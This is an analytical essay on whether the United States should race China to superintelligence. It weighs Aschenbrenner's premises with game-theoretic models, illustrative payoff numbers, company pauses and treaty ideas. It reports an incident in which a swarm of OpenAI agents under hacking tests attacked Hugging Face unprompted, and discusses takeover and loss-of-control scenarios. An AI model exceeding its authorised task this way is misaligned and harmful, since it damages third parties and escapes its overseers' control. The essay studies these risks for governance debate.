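An article in Lawfare argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely endangers international security whoever wins. The first point is a serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner. The second is less serious, since he can agree that everyone would be in danger and still prefer an American winner. But he admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" in such a world, and a war during the race to superintelligence could kill the people the strategy was meant to protect.

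Superintelligence would probably bring a large military advantage, but nobody has shown that it would be decisive against a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Governments may still act on the belief that it would be. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race that seriously endangers the United States itself. Kannegieter compares this belief to domino theory, the Cold War fear that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. That fear led the United States to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam.

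### Is China racing?

Much of the debate is about intentions, but the second premise concerns ability. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He predicted that this would change once the Communist Party took AGI seriously, because China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

He argued that China had the chips and electricity to build the data centres. It could already make chips at the same level of miniaturisation as Nvidia's A100, an older American AI chip, and he estimated that Huawei's version offered a third to a half of the performance for the same money. He thought this was tolerable because manufacturing the chips is only a small part of the cost of a data centre. Electricity would matter more for the largest projects, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity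 as the United States had in total.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be well ahead on algorithms. He thought their better methods might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but only if the companies could keep them secret. He disagreed with people who argue that stolen methods are useless without the unwritten know-how of those who developed them. He said Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training projects, and someone could explain the rest in an hour's phone call.

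The evidence since then supports part of this forecast. After DeepSeek's releases, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. A year later, in the essay that Axios quotes, he ranked China second only to the United States in AI and called it the country most likely to overtake it. But China does not seem to have built more computing power than its rivals. In 2026 Anthropic still thought democracies had a substantial lead, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the premise that America has about ten times as much computing power as China.

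A government can want AI models good enough to keep its factories, army and exporters competitive without starting a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act as if they wanted to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

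This evidence covers only what China does in public, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. A secret programme might look much the same from outside, at least in its early stages. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But a claim that could justify a race should require fairly strong evidence, and the public evidence is not strong enough.

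The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Anthropic is troubled by such exports and warns of an authoritarian triumph built "on the back of American compute".

None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the forecast is conditional. He expected China to mobilise once the signs were unmistakable, such as AI that does the work of software engineers, companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China might still catch up in the same way. Yet he advises assuming a full Chinese effort now, and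 whether that is prudent depends on what would trigger one. America would lose part of its lead by waiting if China would mobilise anyway. But if China would mobilise mainly because it saw America racing, acting on the assumption would help make it true, which is what Rendall and colleagues fear.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, raises a third possibility, that China's leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", content to let the Americans get there first and then exploit what they have learned. If China can copy each advance after a roughly fixed delay, an American sprint brings superintelligence closer for both countries without extending the American lead. Better security at American companies would lengthen the delay without a sprint.

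### An example with invented numbers

The evidence suggests that the premises are, more or less, partly true. If so, whether racing protects everyone depends on how several risks compare. The numbers below are invented, only to show how the judgements fit together.

Count a future led by the United States as worth 1, a future led by its rival as worth v, and loss of control as worth 0. If America does not race, the chance of losing control is 0.1, and if humans keep control, America comes first with probability 0.6. If America races, the chance of losing control rises to 0.2 and its chance of coming first rises to 0.9. Racing is better on average if

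0.8(0.9 + 0.1v) > 0.9(0.6 + 0.4v)

Multiplying out gives 0.72 + 0.08v > 0.54 + 0.36v, which holds if v is below 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. Racing cuts the chance of a rival-led future by 28 percentage points, from 36% to 8%. It raises the chance of an American-led future by 18 points and the chance of loss of control by 10. On these numbers, someone who thinks a rival-led future would be half as good as an American-led one should race, and someone who thinks it would be three-quarters as good should not.

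The value of v reflects a moral and political judgement about how much worse a rival's victory would be for the world. Anyone who expects it to bring a permanent global dictatorship will set v near zero, or below zero if they think such a future worse than extinction. The value also depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If nuclear deterrence survives, the loser of the race keeps its independence, so the outcome depends less on who wins and v is closer to 1.

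The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 represents how much racing improves America's chances, which depends on China's ability and intentions. The rise from 0.1 to 0.2 represents the added danger from racing. Aschenbrenner would probably say this second number should fall instead, since he expects a longer lead to buy time for safety.

Small changes in these judgements can reverse the answer:

| Invented case | America comes first, if humans keep control (without racing → with racing) | Loss of control (without racing → with racing) | Racing is better if v is below |
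|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.64 |
| China is not trying to win | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Racing adds no danger | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 1 |

The second row shows why China's intentions matter so much. If America would probably come first anyway, racing leaves the overall chance of an American-led future at 72%, and the only change is that loss of control becomes more likely and a rival-led future less likely. Racing is then a mistake unless the rival's victory would be at least as bad as losing control to AI.

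How much racing improves America's chance of winning also depends on what "racing" means. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2%. This figure is not a probability of winning, but if the demands changed America's chance of winning by a similarly small amount, a jump from 0.6 to 0.9 would be far too large to describe the difference between regulating American companies and leaving them alone. It might describe the difference between a national crash programme and a halt that China did not join. An argument against halting without China therefore does not show that safety rules would make America lose the race.

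This calculation leaves out the risk of war. If racing also carried a 5% chance of a war that destroyed everything, and holding back carried none, the threshold for v would fall from 0.64 to about 0.51. The calculation also leaves out a treaty, because it compares only racing and holding back. A treaty that held could lower the chance of losing control without handing victory to the rival, and might be better than either policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Aschenbrenner's fifth premise rules out a treaty. Without that premise, showing that racing is better than holding back unilaterally would not show that racing is best.

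## Whether a national lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner's fourth premise could appeal even to someone who cares only about extinction, not who runs the world. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. It might pause for six months during the intelligence explosion while researchers check that they can trust the new systems, or move a large share of its computers from making AI more capable to making it safer. A country with a rival close behind could do neither without risking its lead.

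### What six months costs

If a leader is 24 months ahead and pauses for six months while its rival carries on as before, it is still 18 months ahead. If it had been only two months ahead, it would now be four months behind. Aschenbrenner contrasts these two leads, and he expects that with a two-month lead America would race "no holds barred" for fear of China's intelligence explosion. Diverting computing power to safety research reduces the lead more slowly than pausing. If progress is proportional to computing power, a leader that diverts half of it for a year loses six months of its lead.

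A pause shrinks the lead less if the rival is slow. If chip controls hold the rival to half the leader's pace, then during a six-month pause the rival makes only as much progress as the leader would make in three months. A leader that began the pause four months ahead would still be one month ahead, whereas it would be two months behind if the rival had matched its pace.

Theft would erase such a lead. If a government plans a six-month pause because it has a two-year lead, and a rival then steals the weights of the government's automated AI researcher, the pause would put the government six months behind. Aschenbrenner adds that a less careful rival could get through the intelligence explosion faster than the country it stole from.

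A lead also shrinks when rivals steal ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, the key ideas would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind and there would be very little time for safety research. He therefore rejects proposals to put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

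A leader would also give up more progress by pausing during an intelligence explosion, when it would have the best reason to stop, than by pausing for the same length of time before one. On Aschenbrenner's figures, AI training normally becomes about three times as efficient each year, but an explosion could bring a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A six-month pause would give up less than a doubling at the normal pace, but a gain of about 300-fold in the middle of the explosion. A rival with its own automated researchers could make that gain during the pause.

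How a country gets its lead also matters, because speeding up its own programme can leave less time to solve alignment. Suppose America would reach superintelligence in 48 months and China in 60. A crash programme brings the American date forward to 36 months and leaves the Chinese date unchanged, so the lead doubles from 12 months to 24. If America then spends six months of that lead on safety, it reaches superintelligence in month 42, still 18 months ahead, but researchers have had six months less to solve alignment than they would have had without the crash programme. To give them as much time as before, America would have to spend the whole year it had gained on safety.

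Aschenbrenner could answer that researchers may learn more about alignment in six months with a nearly superhuman system, which they could both study and use to help with the research, than in a year with today's models. This is probably his best reply, but it depends on America actually stopping at that point.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

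A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the previous section, v was the value of a rival-led future, so e = 1 − v.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners gains them little. When μ is close to zero, a team can win only by cutting corners, and no team takes any precautions.

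The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. This is easiest to follow when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the second team, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

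s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead doubles to 0.8, the chance falls to 20%.

Aschenbrenner's premise holds in this model, since a longer lead makes disaster less likely. But halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. With the original lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is also 20%. If a government doubles its lead by persuading everyone that defeat would be a catastrophe, and enmity doubles as a result, the chance of disaster stays the same.

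Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. In this case, China's fear of an American victory therefore limits an American leader's caution. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference and shared benefits could reduce that fear, but he would have America make it only once America was clearly going to win. In the model, the offer would improve safety only if China believed it while China could still overtake America.

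The most capable team wins in each of the equilibria. Cutting corners makes the result more dangerous without ever changing who builds the first AI, because the other teams cut corners too.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The paper compares three situations that differ in what the teams know about capability. A team's own capability is x, and safety cannot go above 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
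|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. If neither knows any capabilities, each chooses safety of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33%. If both know everything, it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. Other values give these results for two teams:

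| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorant teams are the safest in every row. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two ignorant teams are already completely safe, so a team that learns it is far ahead cannot become any safer. A team that learns its rival is close takes risks, and in this example the gap is too small for complete safety three times out of four. Neither of the other two columns is always safer than the other. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

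The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With μ = 2, e = 1 and full information, it rises from 42% with two teams to about 67% with five. This favours merging American companies into one national project, but only if the merger does not increase enmity between the countries.

These results make it hard to say whether a country should keep its progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more when capability and enmity are low and keep private knowledge secret when either is higher, but they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In Hatz's review, some historians of the early nuclear age argue that secrecy also damages an organisation's own deliberations. Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only information about capability, not whether teams could make each other more cautious by proving that they had taken precautions.

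Nobody knows the real values of μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot steal anything. In another model that Hatz describes, investing in safety can raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Would the leader slow down?

The leader in the model knows exactly how far ahead it is and takes as much safety as its lead allows. Futerman doubts that a government would do either. He argues that to get a long lead through a national crash programme, political leaders must first convince people that the country's survival depends on superintelligence, and to use that lead for safety, they must then convince the same people that the country can safely wait. He expects the habit of thinking in terms of survival and supremacy to persist even when the country is ahead.

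The first of his two historical examples is the Manhattan Project, which began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then, but the work went on, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the project than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb.

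America was still at war with Japan, so it had a reason to finish the atomic bomb that had nothing to do with Germany. The example shows that a programme can continue after the race it was built for has ended, because officials find another use for what it produces. It is weaker evidence that officials wrongly believed they were still racing. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, so America had a lead of about four years, though it could not have known this in 1945.

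The missile gap is a clearer case of an imagined race. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

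That was fewer than the Air Force had wanted, so the government did set a limit. Once a country has enough missiles to survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, more of them add little. It is harder to say what would be enough in a race for superintelligence if the winner expects a decisive advantage and the loser expects to be at the winner's mercy.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Tests of its abilities are also often unreliable, so a government might have only a rough idea of its lead. Suppose its analysts thought the lead was between three months and 21. The midpoint is a year, which would be enough for a six-month pause, but officials who feared for the nation's survival would plan for three months and refuse to pause. The time available for safety would depend on the lowest plausible estimate, and the officials who make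 such estimates have reason to be pessimistic.

Officials might also accept the danger knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Cold War Americans who said "Better dead than Red" reasoned similarly about nuclear war.

Despite this objection, a leader might still slow down. If officials came to fear their own AI more than the rival's, they would want to use the lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. But his plan requires them to fear China enough to fund a crash programme and then, at some unpredictable moment, to fear the technology more. An alarming accident could cause that change, but a safety plan should not have to depend on one.

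### Racing as a choice

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing even for a country that would probably win. They define racing as making it the main aim of AI policy to speed up and reach AGI before others. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its companies and tries to slow its competitors. By this definition, a country that stops for six months to work on safety is no longer racing, so Aschenbrenner wants America to race and then stop.

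At first they grant much of the case for racing, including that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its holder a decisive advantage and that rivals will race too. They still list five ways in which the race could end in a catastrophe that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- Whoever controls AGI uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
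- A rival starts a war to prevent this.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until everything collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. Some could also arise long after the first AGI.

A lead helps mainly with the first of these dangers. It could make the next two worse, because a country far ahead of its rivals has more power to misuse, and those rivals have more reason to attack before its lead grows. A six-month pause for alignment research would not help much with a handover of power that took decades.

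Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present the case for speed fairly. AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so delaying it would delay those benefits. Alignment researchers may also need advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing AI also slows alignment research. This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's plan, which saves the pause for when such systems exist, but it makes the timing of the pause more important.

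They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both race than if neither does. They caution that only the order of these numbers matters, not their size.

A small change to the numbers, invented here, makes their objection easier to see. Suppose each country that races adds a danger that causes a loss of r to each country, so each loses 2r if both race.

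| Size of the danger | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | race | race |
| r between 1 and 2 | hold back | race |
| r above 2 | hold back | hold back |

The first row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a country should race only if it expects the other to, which is close to the paper's conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. In the third row, racing would not be justified even if a country knew for certain that China was racing.

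The row that applies to the real world depends on how dangerous the race is, which the paper cannot determine by logic alone. It can show that people who call racing obviously rational have already assumed that the danger is small compared with what a country gains by winning.

### How long is the American lead?

The size of the lead decides whether a six-month pause is affordable, but nobody has a good measure of it. Two 2026 studies come up because they compare the best models with those that follow. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, reported their result in the title of a May article, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

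An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. The gap between open and closed models is not a reliable measure of how far China is behind the United States, even though many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. American companies release open models too, a Chinese company can keep its best model closed, and either country may have systems that it has not released at all. The British comparison is narrower still because it covers only hacking, and a country could be close behind in hacking but further behind in automating AI research.

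Two countries with equally good models could also progress at very different speeds if one had far more chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* claims that democracies have such an advantage. It came out on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), Anthropic argued that closing the loopholes in those controls could secure a lasting advantage through 2028. An advantage in chips could reduce how much of its lead a country loses by pausing, as in the example of a rival held to half speed, but estimating the effect in months requires knowing how quickly each side turns computing power into better AI.

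Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks the more basic question of which abilities the leader is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that talk of an AI lead leaves out manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances, and that if AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, there is little reason to assume the United States will still control it. The lead that matters for safety is the time before a rival could start its own intelligence explosion, which neither of the two studies measures.

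### Companies that slowed down

There is more evidence on whether developers will slow down at all, though it concerns companies. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested on their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents of its own, said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

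These pauses show that a company can stop profitable work while competitors are close behind, contrary to a simple account of the race. But the companies stopped after something had gone wrong, and the first pauses lasted weeks. A planned six-month delay over a danger nobody had yet seen would be much harder.

A close race can weaken such promises, as Anthropic's policy shows. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now matches Aschenbrenner's reasoning, since only a developer with a lead would stop. The promise therefore gives no protection in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

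A lead does not guarantee that a company will use the extra time for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further than Anthropic's rules required. As Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies must slow the rate at which their models improve, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

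1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

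Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier.

Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are good enough to learn from, and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. His view supports the idea that a pause is more useful once capable systems exist.

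The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports chip controls and better protection against model theft. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, also notes that he acknowledges the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If the lead is only a few months, most of the extra year or two would have to come from holding China back or from an agreement with it.

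In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that it must slow down. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that a leading company can better persuade others to copy its safety practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi cites this admission and argues that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race to superintelligence as well. The same could happen between countries if China is the fast follower that Mueller describes.

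A leader can also find a slowdown attractive because, if all the companies slow down equally, the one in front stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called on everyone to slow down. This makes Amodei's call weaker evidence that a leader will give up its own advantage, although it might explain why leaders would agree to slow down together.

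It is hard to know how much of this carries over to states. A company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence, while a government may believe that it will lose the country. In the race model's terms, enmity is probably lower between companies than between states, so companies' willingness to pause is weak evidence of what the American or Chinese government would do. Companies also answer to courts, insurers and regulators, and great powers have no comparable authority above them. A government can, however, order all the companies in its own country to slow down at once, so that none loses its place to a domestic rival, though it cannot order foreign companies to do the same.

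## Whether rival states could agree to limits instead

An agreement between governments could slow American and Chinese companies at the same time. Aschenbrenner discusses the idea in one paragraph and a footnote of Situational Awareness. He reasons that a government will take the dangers seriously only once it believes AGI is close, and will then also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. The belief that leads both sides to negotiate would therefore also tempt each to cheat. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, even though he considers them a much easier problem.

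### Breaking out of a limit

In arms control, breakout means abandoning a limit, often in secret, and getting too far ahead for anyone to respond. Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote that the danger depends on how many weapons the limit allows. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. Even if one of them had started a crash programme, the other could still have destroyed it, and a small country that built a few bombs could not have threatened to defeat either. Breakout would be more dangerous after disarmament to zero. Suppose one side secretly builds 100 warheads. If both sides already have 5,000, little changes, but if both have none, the cheater gains a monopoly.

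He thinks limits are also unstable when technology changes fast, and points to cases after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty. An AI agreement would have both problems if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive advantage.

Cheating on an agreement would fail if rivals could notice it, and then stop the cheater or catch up, before the cheater reached a decisive advantage. If the agreement let both countries work right up to the edge of an intelligence explosion, a cheater might need only a few months to reach that advantage. If it stopped them two years short of that point, a cheater would need much longer, and inspections could help rivals notice sooner. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong against the later limit but considerably weaker against the earlier one.

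The two countries could also keep their chips and engineers, as an equivalent of the spare warheads. A country that discovered cheating could then restart its own programme at once, and would be behind only by the time it had taken to notice. That might be enough against a rival who needs years to turn better AI into weapons, but it would not reassure anyone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that a single month could matter.

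### An offer from the winner

Aschenbrenner would rather wait until America is clearly winning before offering China noninterference and shared benefits. He expects Beijing to accept because it would have no other option, and he intends the offer partly to prevent last-ditch attacks on American projects.

But if American officials can see they are about to win, Chinese officials can probably see it too, perhaps sooner, since they know how badly their own programme is doing. At that point China has no offer yet and can still do great damage. Aschenbrenner describes this danger in another footnote, where he says there would be a limited time before the leader pulled away for good, and a big incentive to disable its computing clusters in that time.

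China would also have to trust the promise. After a decisive American victory, nobody could punish the United States for breaking its word, and a later president might not feel bound by it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would not take comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. The nuclear nonproliferation regime, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model, did not require this much trust from the other great powers. The Soviet Union and China kept their own bombs, whereas his deal would leave China vulnerable to a weapon it did not have.

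The United States could make the promise more believable by offering the deal early, while China could still refuse, and by giving China something hard to take back, such as joint control of some data centres. But that would be a binding agreement between close rivals, and Aschenbrenner says such agreements cannot last.

### Reasons to attack first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, and use it to argue against him. They also assume that states care most about their own survival, which international relations scholars call defensive realism. If both assumptions hold, China must regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. China would then have reason to attack American data centres or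 chip factories before the project succeeded.

Chinese leaders may find a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike more tempting than a nuclear attack, because they might hope to set America back without provoking an all-out response.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no rival to beat.
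- America might hide the project. But rivals could watch its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China might expect to win, and so hold its fire. But it would expect that only in a very close race, which leaves no time for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears. If they cannot, an attack may be China's only remaining option. Aschenbrenner wants America to secure its laboratories, but concentrating the work in a few guarded sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to hit.

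As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game do not risk their own cities, so this is weak evidence of how real governments would act.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not destroy the programme. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues still take the danger seriously, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm China just as much. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for the two countries to fight. Aschenbrenner compares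 its position to most uranium deposits lying under Berlin in 1960.

This criticism is stronger against a race for total dominance than against ordinary competition, because the more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more reason the loser has to attack.

### When holding back pays

If racing is this dangerous, each government might prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a country wants to race only if its rival does.

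In Katzke and Futerman's example, read as their argument requires, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

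Other payoffs, invented here, give very different answers:

| Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back while the rival races | Hold back if the chance that the rival does too is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 12 | 0 | never |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner sees the situation. The third row is more troubling for Katzke and Futerman, because both countries still prefer mutual restraint by a wide margin and would still gain very little by racing alone. Each simply fears trusting the other and losing. Assuming that superintelligence brings total domination increases that fear.

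Katzke and Futerman's own paper gives a stricter example. In it, America believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. America considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it builds. With these numbers, America would hold back only if an agreement made it at least 90% sure that China was complying, far more than the 11% above.

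In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad loss of control must look before pausing is in each state's own interest. They model a race between a leader and a laggard. In the model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slows it down, but it can still win later.

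A simplified version with invented odds illustrates this. For each state, a safe victory counts as 1, defeat as 0 and loss of control by either side as −C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins is safe. The leader wins 80% of the time if both states behave alike, 90% if it races alone and 60% if only the laggard races. If the leader pauses, pausing is worth 0.2 to the laggard and racing is worth 0.4(0.85 − 0.15C), so the laggard does better by pausing only if C is above about 2.3. The leader will pause even if the laggard races once C is above about 0.9.

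So if both governments think that losing control would be one and a half times as bad as victory would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. This suggests that negotiators will have more trouble with the country that is behind. In other cases, both states race, both pause, or either can happen depending on trust between them. The paper finds that pausing becomes easier if winning brings less of an advantage over the loser, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

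Roussel and colleagues believe that people's estimates of C are rising. They cite warnings from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what Xi Jinping and the American president believe, and polls of the American public are weak evidence of that. Two of the paper's seven writers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

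### Threats of sabotage

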